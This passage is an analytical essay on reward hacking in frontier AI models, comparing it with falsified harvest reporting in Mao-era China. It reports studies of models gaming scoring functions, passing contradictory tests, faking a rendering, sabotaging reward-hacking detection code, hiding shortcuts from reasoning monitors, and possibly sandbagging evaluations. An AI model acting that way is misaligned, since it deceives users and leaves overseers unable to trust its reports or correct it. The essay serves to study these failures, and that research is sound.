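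METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some of the first careful counts of how often models cheat in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on a set of AI research problems. In one case, METR asked o3 to make a program faster, and it instead found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

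The same model therefore cheated more than 40 times as often on one set of tasks as on the other. METR suggested that this was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. Access to the measure may matter as much as capability. County officials in 1958 had a similar advantage, since they wrote the harvest reports and knew exactly how superiors would judge those reports.

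For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests for programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A solution could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass was a case of cheating. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. Telling models to stop and report a contradiction greatly reduced cheating on some tasks. The benchmark puts unusual pressure on models, so the 76% rate does not mean that GPT-5 cheats on most ordinary tasks.

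Developers have also lowered some of these rates while making their models more capable. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave a confident answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample meant to represent ordinary use, OpenAI judged 4.8% of o3's responses deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 on AM-Bench is a more recent example.

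These figures cannot be combined into a single trend, because each comes from different tasks and a different definition of cheating. GPT-5, for example, did well on the missing images but badly on the impossible tests. Falling rates are good evidence that capability doesn't make reward hacking unavoidable. They are weaker evidence that the underlying tendency has gone, since developers may mostly have removed the kinds of cheating they knew how to look for.

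Some cheating is also hard to detect. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a freelance design project in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, a picture that should have come from its 3D model. An evaluator had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to discover this. An AI judge has the same limits as the AI that did the work. Any count of reward hacking includes only detected cases, so the true rate could rise while the measured rate falls.

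### Whether models know that users would object

A model that cheats may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may know that the user would object and cheat anyway.

After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its strategy matched what the user had intended, and it answered "no" in ten out of ten attempts. The sample is tiny, and o3 may have considered the question only when METR asked it. But the result rules out the simplest version of Mitchell's argument for this model, because o3 could work out what the user wanted and its training had not made it act on that.

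OpenAI treats understanding and restraint as separate achievements. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it describes the model as its most aligned with human intentions and claims marked progress both in how well the model understands what users want and in how well it limits its own behavior. If understanding reliably produced restraint, there would be little reason to train or test for both.

Whether a model treats cheating as permitted also seems to matter. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real training environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the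 work 12% of the time.

They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to see itself as a rule-breaker when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission. If so, the model's grasp of what people want makes the harm from cheating worse, because it must understand the rules to learn that it is breaking them.

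### A penalty that taught a model not to mention shortcuts

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

Google did the same thing by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the penalty was working.

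These two percentages do not fully determine how many shortcuts the model took. Suppose it took 1,000 before the penalty and both percentages are based on the same shortcuts. It would have discussed 888 and left 112 unmentioned. After the penalty, it would have discussed about 346. If those were 63.6% of its shortcuts, it would have taken about 545 in all. The penalty would then have reduced shortcuts by nearly half but increased the number left unmentioned from 112 to about 198. If the percentages have different bases, the total may not have fallen at all.

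Even on the favourable reading, the developers might have been worse off, because they could have found and corrected the 888 shortcuts that the model discussed, while the hidden ones would have been much harder to find. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Of the AI results, this one most closely resembles the reporting spiral in China, where punishing bad news made reports less accurate. Training made whatever the penalty missed more common, in this case silence. This could happen without the model fearing punishment as an official did. As in China, the people in charge, here the developers, would have become more confident in a false belief as their information got worse.

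Someone also noticed the discrepancy in this case. Google could compare what the model wrote with what it did, while the Chinese government could not make such a comparison for most harvests. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### From tests to large-scale harm

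None of these experiments put an AI in charge of anything like a country's grain supply. The worst outcomes were wasted computing, a useless legal answer or a fake picture. Predicting large-scale harm from these results requires knowing how errors add up when many copies of a model do important work.

Shared errors can do more harm than independent ones. Suppose that copies of one AI manage grain supplies in 1,000 counties, and that each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 counties fail each year, rarely more than 20, and the others can send help. If every copy has the same flaw and it shows up under the same conditions, all 1,000 counties fail together in one year out of 100 on average. Both cases average 10 failures a year, but only the second could cause a national famine.

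The results on incoherence are therefore reassuring about one route to disaster, provided that errors vary between copies as they do between attempts, which is not certain. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as models grow more capable. Copies would also tend to share an exploit that raises a score, because training favours it in every copy.

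People can also reduce scattered errors easily by averaging repeated attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from $E$ separate attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for questions because the system can try again before anyone acts on the answer. It is much less useful for actions in the world, since a planner that has already sold the grain reserve cannot average that decision with other attempts. A single inconsistent action could still do serious damage if nobody can reverse it.

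Averaging does not correct a wrong objective. If all 32 attempts are optimized for reported tonnage, their average will be too, and will probably yield more of it than a single attempt would.

The tests also cover much shorter periods than the historical cases. Agents on the Remote Labor Index get up to 24 hours of computing time per project, whereas the Aral Sea shrank over decades while planners kept choosing irrigation. An AI that cheats on a short programming task has shown that it will exploit a measure when it easily can, but not that it would keep doing so for years, despite opposition and increasingly obvious damage. The experiments on long tasks suggest that 2025 models would lose track of what they were doing well before then, and nobody can say yet how quickly later models will improve on this.

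Models may also behave differently outside tests. Developers have begun to check for this, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether the model recognized evaluations and deliberately underperformed in them. If a model can tell a test from real use, a low rate of cheating in tests shows much less about how it behaves elsewhere, just as an inspector in Huanjiang learned little about the harvest from a plot that officials had prepared for visitors.
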